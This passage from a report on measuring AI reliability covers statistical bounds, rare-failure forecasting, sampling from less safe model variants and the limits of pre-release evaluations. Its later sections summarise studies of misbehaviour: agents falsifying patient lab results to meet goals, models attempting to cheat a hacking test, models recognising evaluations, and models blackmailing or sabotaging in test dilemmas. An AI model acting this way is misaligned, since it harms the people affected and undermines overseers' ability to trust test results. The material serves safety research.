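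More information leads to a stricter demand because, once the log shows a missed danger, the worst case includes a monitor that meets the overall target and almost never misses a danger. An unreliable monitor would be far more likely to produce the recorded miss. If the assessor has set a minimum failure rate only for the two failure types combined, a good monitor might never miss a danger at all. One miss then rules out such a monitor, and no number of later successes restores the confidence. That is too harsh for most real monitors. The assessor can avoid this problem by using evidence that similar monitors make both errors to set a minimum rate for each type.

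An AI agent's log has the same weakness if it records both a wrongly paid refund and a needless refusal as "task failed". When the types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible split and using the lowest result.

### Tests that resemble one another

All of these calculations assume that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao let the assessor doubt that assumption. Their model has two unknowns, the failure probability and the chance that the test after a failure also fails. If the second is larger than the first, failures and successes both come in clusters.

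Their example has 75% confidence in 1 in 100,000 and a claim of 1 in 10,000. If the assessor also gives 1% probability to clustered outcomes, the guaranteed confidence rises to about 97.5% at around 54,000 clean tests, then falls to about a third by 500,000.

A system that just meets the target has a real chance of failing at least once in 500,000 tests. In an extremely clustered system, an initial success means that every later test succeeds too, so a longer clean run is no further evidence against clustering. Extreme clustering, which began as a 1% doubt, therefore eventually becomes the better explanation for a clean record. In practice, this doubt might represent tests that are all too easy or a grader that misses failures. Salako and Zhao find that a record with a few isolated failures can even justify more confidence than a perfect one, because it shows that the tests can produce and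 detect a failure. A shop can get some of this benefit by planting known errors among the graded answers.

Clustering deserves more attention with agents than with single questions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) apply a related method to language models in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, using a range of priors instead of one. They assume that each task starts in a fresh session, and say that agents carrying memory between tasks need a different model.

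### From the old version to the new one

When a developer updates a system, an assessor can discard the earlier version's record or count it in full. Rules in several industries lean towards counting it. Standards for industrial and automotive software accept "proven in use" arguments, American medical-device regulation uses "substantial equivalence", and transport safety uses "globally at least equivalent". Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, group these under the principle that a new system should be "no worse than the existing system", and observe that the rules do not specify how much weight such a judgement should carry.

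Zhao and colleagues put a number on it. The assessor keeps the earlier beliefs about the old version and adds a confidence φ that the new one is no worse. The worst prior now has three points:

- Both versions exactly meet the target.
- Both are just too dangerous for the claim.
- The old version is as good as the floor allows, and the new one is just too dangerous.

In the car example, with 90% confidence in the old version's target and 69 million clean miles on its record, the new version needs:

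| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

A doubt of one in a hundred requires 19 million miles. The last row is higher than the 69 million miles the old version needed with no predecessor, because that figure relied on 90% confidence that the old version met the target. For the new version, 90% and 80% together guarantee only 70% confidence, since the two doubts may not overlap. An assessor who started afresh at 70% would need about 194 million miles, so the old record reduces the miles needed, but not by much.

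A longer record on the old version helps only up to a point. At 80% confidence, the new version's requirement never falls much below 160 million miles. It rises again to about 260 million after 10 billion clean miles on the old version, and to about 1.2 billion after 100 billion. Zhao and colleagues call this the "too good to be true" case. A car that only just met the target would have one death in about nine billion miles, so 100 billion miles without any suggest that the old version was far better than its target. Being no worse than such a car is a much stronger claim than the assessor had in mind when choosing 80%, and the possibility that the new version falls short then has the most influence on the result. At 99% confidence, the new version needs no tests if the old one has between about 93 million and 14 billion clean miles.

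The same approach applies to an unchanged system in a new setting. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider a car that has been driven in one city through winter and will now be driven there in summer, when difficult situations make up 9% of driving instead of 14%. They set 90% confidence that the car will perform no worse in summer, and leave a method for deriving that number from such data to later work. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios reduce the number of summer scenarios needed by about 120, and further winter driving helps less and less. The example does not include software updates.

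Self-driving car companies have reported how often a human had to take over, and the rate has fallen over the years. Zhao and colleagues accept extrapolating such trends for planning but reject it as evidence that the latest version is safe. The average can fall even if some updates make things worse, and a forecast based on past versions would not reflect a bad update until failures began to occur.

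### Where the confidence could come from

One objection to the method is that it requires a level of confidence, such as 90%, that nobody can justify for a kind of model that did not exist last year.

To set the prior probability that a system is as good as claimed, Zhao and colleagues would look at similar systems that passed similar checks and take the proportion that proved as good as claimed after long use. They would then lower this figure somewhat for caution. Salako and Muhammad would also draw on independent tests, the quality of the development process and formal methods for questioning experts. If several values remain defensible, they recommend repeating the calculation with each.

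This reply works best for simple components. The 90% in the car example assumes that a conventional safety system, simple enough to verify, backs up the machine learning. In the shop example, the refund cap plays that role, and confidence in the cap can survive a change of model. There is little history to support similar confidence in the model itself. An assessor would need 29 comparable claims, all of which held, to show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of such claims hold. Checking each claim requires knowing the true failure rate of an earlier system, and for very strict targets, establishing that rate poses the same problem as assessing the new system.

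The required mileage is also most sensitive to prior confidence where the method saves the most driving. In the car example, 90% prior confidence requires 69 million miles, 94% requires about 18 million and 95% requires none. Few experts could explain why they hold one of these confidence levels rather than another.

The confidence that a new version is no worse than the last is easier to check, because developers have released many successors. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in 40 scenarios where breaking a rule would help them reach a performance goal. In one, an agent could falsify patients' laboratory results to fill a clinical trial. Of nine successors to 2025 models, five broke the rules less often than their predecessors and four did so more often. Most of the changes were within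 sampling noise, but two of the increases exceeded it. The share of runs in which the agent broke a rule rose from 6% to 21% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, and from 40% to 63% between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20.

Nine pairs on one stress test are a small sample, and a developer that checks each release against its predecessor may do better on the failures it checks for. Still, five in nine is far below 99%. If the assessor in the car example used five in nine as the confidence that the new version is no worse, the assessor would need about 280 million clean miles, slightly more than RAND's figure for a car with no history.

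Other comparisons also find setbacks. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded more often on newer models than on older ones in the GPT and Claude families, but less often in two other families. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), automated attacks drew harmful content from Google's Gemma 2 in 19% of attempts, Gemma 3 in 34% and Gemma 4 in 12%, although the study had only three runs per model. Attacks that worked on one generation worked on another less than 8% of the time, so the old version's known weaknesses are a poor guide to the new one's. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a study of the security of AI-written code, warns that comparing only the first and latest versions can hide a setback in between. An update that improves average performance can still introduce new errors, and *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level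 LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no single measure that reliably identifies the questions that the old model answered correctly and the new one gets wrong.

Developers now replace models within months. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, a 2025 model, had a successor by February 2026, and two of Alibaba's 2025 Qwen models had theirs by April. A busy chatbot can soon build up a new record, but a hospital agent that handles 50 cases a week cannot. Suppose assessors had 90% prior confidence that the agent's old version failed at most once in 10,000 cases, and it then handled 830 cases without a failure. Together, these would support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000. If the assessors are 80% confident that the update is no worse, the new version needs about 2,200 cases without a failure to support the same claim. That would take ten months, and the developer may well have replaced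 it again by then.

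## Forecasting rare failures from test data

The hospital agent needs about 2,200 clean cases because each case counts only as a pass or a failure. But two inputs can both pass even when one has almost no chance of causing a failure and the other causes one in every fifty attempts. An assessor who measures this difference can learn more from the same number of inputs.

### How close an input came to failing

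The *elicitation probability* of an input is the chance that a single sampled answer to it shows a given unwanted behaviour. The failure probability is the average elicitation probability over the inputs the model receives in real use.

Testing only one answer per request can miss harmful answers that a model gives rarely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse such requests, and had another model judge the answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always picked the most probable token. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

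Sampling 10,000 answers per input is slow, but a single pass through the model is enough to calculate the probability of one exact piece of text, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, ten tokens with a probability of one quarter each have a combined probability of about one in a million, which sampling could confirm only with millions of answers. This calculation understates the danger, because a model can give the same harmful instructions in many different words.

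### Extending a line to deployment size

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use elicitation probabilities to predict failures that are too rare to appear in the test set. Their "Gumbel-tail" method has five steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every test input.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate what share of all inputs would score at least as high. Among 1,000 inputs, this is about 1 in 1,000 for the top score and 1 in 100 for the tenth.
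4. Fit a straight line between the scores and the logarithms of these shares.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n, where n is the number of inputs in deployment, and convert the score there back to a probability.

Suppose the worst of 100 inputs has an elicitation probability of 0.000001 and the worst of 1,000 has 0.0001. Then −log p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. A straight line through the two scores means that it falls by another third with every further tenfold increase:

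| Number of inputs | −log p of the worst input | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | −1.41 | 0.017 |

None of the 1,000 test inputs would normally have produced a failure, yet the worst of 100,000 inputs is forecast to fail about once in 60 attempts. This forecast is sensitive to the few test inputs most likely to fail. If the highest failure probability among the 1,000 had been 0.00003, the forecast would have been 0.0027, about a sixth as high.

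The total risk is larger than the risk from the worst input. If the line in the example holds for all inputs, the average elicitation probability is about 1.3 in a million, and a deployment of 100,000 inputs has about a 12% chance of at least one failure. A count of 1,000 clean passes would only have given an upper bound of 3 in 1,000 on the failure probability. The forecast is far more informative, but unlike the 3/n bound, it is an estimate that depends on the line.

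Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many random values follows one of three patterns, and for one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the plot in step 4 is nearly straight at the top. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel pattern by analogy with language model training, in which the average of −log p falls in a regular way as training continues. They regard drawing more inputs and keeping the worst as a similar kind of optimisation. The analogy makes a straight line plausible but does not prove it, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts were.

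### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make or use ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A Claude model without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 requests for each. The researchers divided these into evaluation sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 requests and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They forecast the highest elicitation probability in each deployment set and compared the forecast with the measured value. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, all now old. A failure usually meant producing one fixed sentence of instructions.

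For comparison, they fitted a log-normal curve to all the test inputs, so that ordinary inputs also shaped the forecast for extreme ones. The table gives average errors in powers of ten:

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst input | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of inputs above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one failure (from 1,000 test inputs) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

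For the worst input, the Gumbel-tail forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve. Its average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so the forecasts outside the factor of ten missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Most of these misses probably involved probabilities too small to matter, since the average error in plain probability was below 0.02.

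Producing a fixed sentence is a narrow definition of failure, so Jones and colleagues also sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated failure. The forecasts for the worst input were then off by an average of only 0.17 powers of ten. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst input would fail in more than half of its answers. In another experiment, the inputs were 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model), and the failures were power-seeking and similar answers to multiple-choice questions. Those forecasts were also accurate, though a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does as an agent.

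All of these deployments were at most about a thousand times as large as the test sets, because someone had to measure the true values. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of inputs. Going from 1,000 inputs to a billion extends it by a factor of a million, and their experiments cannot show that it stays straight that far.

### When the forecast is too low

For a release decision, a forecast that is too low is worse than one that is too high. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) separates the method's error into parts and finds that one usually makes the forecast too high. The method treats the worst of 1,000 inputs as a one-in-1,000 case. On a logarithmic scale, the worst input is on average rarer than that, so the fitted line rises too steeply. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that only 34% of forecasts were too low.

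Two other errors depend on the model and the inputs. The true line may bend, and if it bends upwards, the forecast is too low. The test set may also miss a rare and dangerous kind of input. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a prompt that occurs once in a hundred million and makes a chat model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test set of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion uses would contain about a hundred. Even a perfect fit to the test data would not reveal this risk, because the line describes only the kinds of input in the test set.

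They then tried the forecast on real prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They counted an answer as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, so its earlier tendency to overestimate risk did not carry over to real prompts. A likely reason is that one model, following one instruction, had written all of Jones and colleagues' requests for a given substance, whereas real users write in many more ways.

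Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the model to make its failures easier to forecast. They repeatedly split the training prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where prompts try to extract a secret password, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. An early version without safeguards improved the forecast partly by making the model worse, raising the highest chance of a leak from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version blocks changes that directly raise a prompt's risk, and the highest chance of a leak fell greatly. A gentler version for toxic prompts cut the squared error by a factor of only 3.2. The method needs training prompts that include the dangerous kind, so developers cannot use it to prepare for kinds they have never thought of.

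### Sampling from a less safe version

The forecast needs an elicitation probability for each test input, and measuring small probabilities by sampling takes many answers. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that measuring a one-in-a-billion event to within about 10% takes around 100 billion answers.

*Importance sampling* reduces this cost. The assessor samples answers from a less safe version of the model, in which failures are common, and then corrects for the difference. Each harmful answer receives a weight:

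weight = probability of the answer under the original model ÷ its probability under the less safe version

The estimate is the sum of the weights of the harmful answers, divided by the number of all answers sampled. Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the less safe version once in ten, and every harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely under the less safe version. About 50 of 500 samples from the less safe version will be harmful, each with a weight of 1/1,000. Their weights add up to about 0.05, so the estimate is about 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the original's actual rate. Sampling 500 answers from the original would show no harmful answers 95% of the time.

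Angell and colleagues make the less safe version by *steering*. They record the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, take the average difference, and add it to the model's activity while it writes. To keep the two versions similar enough, they also mix in the original model's token probabilities or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

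The correction works only if the less safe version fails in the same ways as the original. Suppose half of the original's failures are blunt instructions and half are hidden in a story, and each kind occurs in 1 in 20,000 answers. The less safe version writes blunt instructions once in ten answers and harmful stories once in 100,000. A run of 500 samples will almost always contain only the blunt kind and give an estimate of 1 in 20,000, half the true figure. About one run in 200 will include a harmful story, whose weight is 5, and the estimate will jump to about 1 in 100. The average over many runs is correct, but nearly every run gives an estimate that is too low, and an assessor cannot tell this from the samples. Yang and colleagues stress that stable weights among the failures an assessor has seen cannot show that there are no others.

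Schwarzer and Niekum prefer extrapolation to importance sampling because importance sampling works by causing many failures, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe. The danger is small when the output is text that only a researcher reads, but an agent with real tools would need a secure test environment.

### Other ways to reach rare answers

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts a technique from physics. The technique starts with a finished answer, cuts it at some point and has the model write a new ending. It then keeps or rejects the new version using a rule that favours extreme scores. After many rounds, the answers are far more extreme than ordinary ones, and a correction similar to importance sampling is used to work out how rare they are. According to a summary of the paper, 8 million answers were enough to study text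 with properties expected once in a hundred trillion.

That text came from a tiny model trained on children's stories and given one fixed opening, and the "failure" was a story too hard for children to read. Many of the extreme cases were one syllable repeated. The method also needs a score that rises gradually towards the failure. Readability provides one, but an agent either deletes a database or doesn't, so someone must first devise a measure of how close it came. Yang and colleagues tried the method on events rarer than about 1 in 100,000 whose true probabilities they knew, and it found none of them.

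One method retrains the model to make a failure more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. It needs no examples of the failure, only a signal related to it. If the failure is that an agent gains extra permissions and deletes data, the signal could be the probability of the delete command. In the most extensive tests, the event was a particular word or word fragment appearing in the output. This let the researchers calculate the true probabilities independently, down to one in a billion, but such events are simpler than most real failures.

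Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, blend the original model with a version that has lost its tendency to refuse. They measure how often various blends comply with a harmful request and extend the trend to the original. If a blend halfway to the original complies 10% of the time and one 70% of the way complies 1% of the time, extending the trend gives about 1 in 3,000 for the original. The claim of 30 times fewer samples comes from one model with 4 billion parameters, and it concerns a different task from Angell and colleagues' 10 to 20 times. Pernice and Aranguri took requests that had produced no compliance in 100 attempts and tested how well each method picked out those that produced it at least once in 100,000. Estimates that were all ten times too high would do just as well on that test, so the result does not show that the estimated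 rates are accurate.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates the rate of rare failures without using a less safe version of the model. The method pauses the original model every few tokens, copies the unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards a failure and drops some of the others. It adjusts the answers' statistical weights to keep the estimate correct on average.

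| Method | What it needs | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Model weights and examples of unsafe answers | 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling |
| Dorman and colleagues | Only the model's answers, plus a gradual score | Estimates far beyond the reach of plain sampling, on a tiny model |
| Yang and colleagues | Model weights and a signal related to the failure | Over 800 times more efficient for events rarer than 1 in 10 million, including training |
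| Pernice and Aranguri | A less safe variant and both models' token scores | Up to 30 times fewer samples for sorting requests |
| Liu and colleagues | The model's internal activity and a failure score | About twice as efficient in the best settings |

The savings are not directly comparable, because the studies used different models, failures and measures of success. However, Liu and colleagues ran both methods with 1,024 samples from Llama-3.1-8B in each of three categories of harmful request. Angell and colleagues' method gave estimates that differed from the reference values by 31%, 44% and 129%, while Liu and colleagues' method was off by 14%, 16% and 26%. Errors of this size are tolerable when the aim is to distinguish a failure rate of one in a thousand answers from one in a million.

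Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of widening the definition of a failure after the sampling. On a small story model, reusing the old samples made Angell and colleagues' estimates 20% to 58% too low, because the less safe version had concentrated on failures that met the original definition. Estimates from one of Liu and colleagues' own versions stayed within 3%. Safety policies change, so a developer who relies on importance sampling should expect to repeat the work each time the definition widens.

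An average error also weights overestimates and underestimates equally. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring rule that can penalise underestimates more heavily, which suits safety decisions better.

### Inputs that nobody sampled

Importance sampling and related methods find rare answers to a known input, but the result may not hold if the input changes slightly. Angell and colleagues used a model to reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobia, they estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer about once in a million attempts. With the worst of the 25 rewordings, the estimate was 19%.

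They then used 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were reliable. But a random split puts rewordings of the same request on both sides, so this tested the method on new wordings of familiar requests. Jones and colleagues also drew their test and deployment inputs from the same source. They suggest that developers collect test inputs from past use or a small trial release, which helps as long as future users behave like past ones.

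Even a random sample can miss some kinds of input. If an assessor draws 1,000 inputs from real use, then by the 3/n rule, a kind of input absent from the sample could still make up as much as 0.3% of all use. If it does, and inputs of that kind always cause a failure, they alone produce a failure probability of 0.3%, which is the same as the upper bound from 1,000 passes with no failures. A forecast can therefore justify a lower figure only if the assessor has grounds to believe that the missing kinds are no more dangerous than the sampled ones. Knowledge of the product may provide such grounds for a shop's refund agent, whose customers ask about a limited range of things. Such grounds are much harder to find for a general-purpose chatbot, and an attacker who adapts to the model's answers can search for a missing kind and then send it as often as they like.

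## Evaluations before release and their limits

Bounds and forecasts are based on the results of planned tests, or evaluations, so any mistake in choosing the tasks or marking the answers also affects the bounds and forecasts.

### Tasks, runs and graders

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, describes the parts of an evaluation. A task has fixed inputs and a criterion for success. The system attempts the task several times, because its behaviour varies from run to run, and a *grader* (a program, a person or another model) scores each run. The grader should check what an agent did as well as what it wrote, because an agent can say it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation.

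Suppose a customer asks the shop's agent for a refund 40 days after buying a kettle, and the policy allows 30 days. The tester sets up a copy of the order database and has a second model play the customer. The agent passes if it pays no refund and explains the policy correctly. A simple program can check the database for a refund, but a person or a model has to judge the explanation. The tester then resets the database so that one run doesn't affect the next.

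Anthropic advises testers to write tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and to prepare a correct solution for each task to prove that it can be done. The set should also include cases where the agent ought to act, because if every customer in the test is ineligible, an agent that refuses everyone gets a perfect score.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built 507 tasks of this kind for shops, travel companies, insurers and office support desks, and ran each model 20 times on every task. A run counted as a success only if it passed every check, including checks that the agent had not altered unrelated records.

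### Eight out of eight

An agent that succeeds in 90% of its runs on a task has a nearly 100% chance of succeeding at least once in eight runs (1 − 0.1⁸) and a 43% chance of succeeding in all eight (0.9⁸). Researchers call these measures pass@k and pass^k, where k is the number of runs.

Success in at least one run measures capability. It is the right figure for a dangerous task such as breaking into a server, because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. It also suits work in which a wrong answer does little harm and is easy to spot. Success in every run measures reliability, which matters more to the shop because if eight customers make the same request, all eight expect the correct answer.

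A tester who has run a task m times and seen c successes can estimate both measures. The estimated probability of success in all k runs is C(c, k)/C(m, k), where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of m. With eight successes in ten runs and k = 5, this gives 56/252, or 22%. Raising the observed 80% to the fifth power would give 33%, but this method overestimates the probability on average.

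These formulas apply to one task at a time. An average of 90% over many tasks could also come from an agent that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth. Both measures would then stay at 90% however large k is. Real agents fall somewhere in between. In Li, Ko and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs and completed 47.5% of the tasks in all 20 runs. If it had succeeded 66.5% of the time on every task, the second figure would have been about 0.03%, so it must handle nearly half of the tasks dependably. The open-weight model Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57.4% of runs but completed only 17.6% of the tasks every time. A shop that compared only the averages would miss most of the difference between the two models. Another open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, completed 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time.

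Coding agents show a similar gap. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), their scores fell by a factor of two to three when they had to succeed in all three runs rather than in at least one.

### Error bars

Repeating an evaluation gives a different score each time. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs of three open-weight models on 500 real software bugs, with ten repeats for each combination of two harnesses and two temperature settings. A model's best and worst scores across the ten repeats differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores varied even at temperature zero. Many papers report gains of two or three points from a single run of each task, and gains that small could be luck.

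Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* how to report the uncertainty in an evaluation score. If an agent passes a share s of n independent tasks, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. An agent that passes 180 of 200 tasks scores 90%, with an interval from about 86% to 94%.

Running each of the 200 tasks eight times produces 1,600 results. Entering n = 1,600 in the formula would shrink the interval to 1.5 points on either side, which is too narrow because repeats of a task are not independent tests. With K runs of each task,

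variance of the score = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task ÷ K) ÷ n

Extra runs reduce only the part of the variance that comes from variation within a task. Miller gives an example in which the tasks' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Compared with one run per task, two runs reduce the total variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of runs reduces it by more than two thirds. To reduce it further, the tester needs new tasks. The correct procedure is to average the runs of each task and treat the 200 averages as the data.

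Related questions cause the same problem. DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error on DROP was 3.05 times as large as the ordinary formula suggested, which made the test about as informative as one with a ninth as many unrelated questions. On a mathematics test that repeats each problem in several languages, the standard error was 1.9 times as large.

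Even a correct interval around a score accounts only for chance variation in which tasks the tester sampled and how the model answered. The problems below can change the score substantially without widening the interval.

### Whether a test measures what it names

A benchmark called "safety" or "reasoning" may measure something narrower than its name suggests. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences for *construct validity*, the degree to which a score supports claims about the quality named in the test.

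About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions, such as that of "harmlessness", to be contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their questions from readily available data. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the test was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

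The exact percentages depend on judgement, since reviewers who independently read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately. The review covers only published benchmarks up to 2024, and a developer's private safety tests may be better or worse. But the errors it describes are easy to make. Bean and colleagues cite questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators, for which the examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A high score on these questions does not predict how well a model will perform with harder numbers.

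Li, Ko and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 69% of runs on the retail tasks but 8% on the car insurance tasks, although both involve looking up records, applying a written policy and updating a database. Someone who tested only the retail tasks and reported the result under a broad label such as "customer service ability" would have greatly overestimated the model's performance on the insurance tasks.

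### Ability that the testers missed

A low score may reflect how the testers ran the model. Bjarnason and colleagues found that one model, DeepSWE-preview, fixed 31.4% of the bugs at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero, using the same harness. Another model, Devstral-2, scored about the same at both settings. A tester who had run DeepSWE-preview at zero to make the results more repeatable would have recorded about a third fewer fixes. For this reason, Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, unless the lower setting is the one under study.

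Further training can also raise a score. Li, Ko and colleagues fine-tuned the small open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B, using the results of their automatic checks as a reward, and its success rate rose from 5.7% to 13.3%. Some of this gain is probably new skill that the model did not have when it was first tested. Whether the skill is new hardly matters to a developer about to publish a model's weights, because anyone who downloads the model can train it further.

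Missing an ability is most serious in tests for dangerous capabilities, because a model's failure is taken as reassuring. Anthropic warns that when a leading model fails every one of many runs of a task, the task is usually broken. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, once ran a hacking test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. The model's persistent attempts to cheat set off a security alert. If the model had given up, its failure would have looked like evidence that it lacked the skill. Having a known working solution guards against this error, and success on easier versions of the task gives some assurance that the test harness works. Even with both checks, a more skilled tester might have got further with the model.

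### Mistakes by graders

Programs that compare an answer with a fixed pattern reject correct answers that come in an unexpected form. Models used as graders can handle more variety, but they are themselves non-deterministic and need checking against human judgement. Sometimes the grading criterion itself is wrong. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task that Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing because it found a loophole in the policy that got the customer a better result. Anthropic considers this a flaw in the test, although the airline might consider the failing grade correct.

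When failures are rare, false alarms can swamp the result. If p is the true failure rate, a grader that catches a share d of the failures and wrongly flags a share f of the good runs reports a rate of

d × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose the shop's agent fails once in 1,000 runs, and the grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good runs. The reported failure rate is then 1.1%, about eleven times the true rate, and about eleven of every twelve flagged runs are actually good. The tester can solve the formula for p, but a small error in f changes the answer greatly. If the tester believes f is 0.9% when it is really 1%, the corrected estimate is about twice the true rate.

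Li, Ko and colleagues used two models to check whether the simulated customers in their tests had made up facts. The models judged 19,390 of the customers' messages, and two people reviewed a sample of 120. The reviewers usually agreed when the models had judged a message sound, but agreed far less often when the models had flagged one. Testers should therefore have people read every flagged run, if there are few enough, and a random sample of the passes to look for missed failures. UK AISI checked its automatic cheating monitor against cases people had found by hand, and still treats the monitor's counts as lower limits.

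### Models that recognise a test

A test may also fail to predict behaviour in service because the model can recognise it as a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish records of tests from records of real use. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each closed family scored highest. Scores also depended on how the question was worded. Questions chosen for one model understated the ability of others by up to 0.08, which is another case of incomplete elicitation.

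Developers' usual tests may be even easier for models to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour. It labelled as tests between 98.9% and 100% of the records from each of six kinds of conventional evaluation, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

A model that can identify a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while it works, and may not act differently if it does. Evidence on whether this awareness changes behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises experiments in which researchers altered models' internal representations of being tested. Safety-related behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. Models that mention the test in their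 written reasoning often behave more safely. Yet when Knecht and colleagues inserted or deleted such remarks in the reasoning of open-weight models, the answers changed little or not at all. The remarks may accompany safer behaviour without causing it, or a model may respond to the test without writing anything about it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link between recognising a test and changing behaviour, but it examined the change in behaviour closely in just one model.

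A test that the model recognised does not necessarily give a false result, and scores from such tests should not all be corrected in the same direction. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues note that a model might behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation is real. Good behaviour in a test that the model recognised is still weaker evidence than the same behaviour in one that it took for real use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

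### Training that fits the test

Developers use further training to correct the faults they find in testing. If the training material closely resembles the test, the model's score can improve much more than the behaviour the test is meant to measure.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, measured this at Anthropic. Their tests put a model in a fictional dilemma in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime in order to reach a goal. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs. The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on answers in which the assistant behaved well:

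| Training material | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and the reasons for it | about 3% |
| The same approach with nearly three times as much material | about 1% |

This training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits that covered other situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

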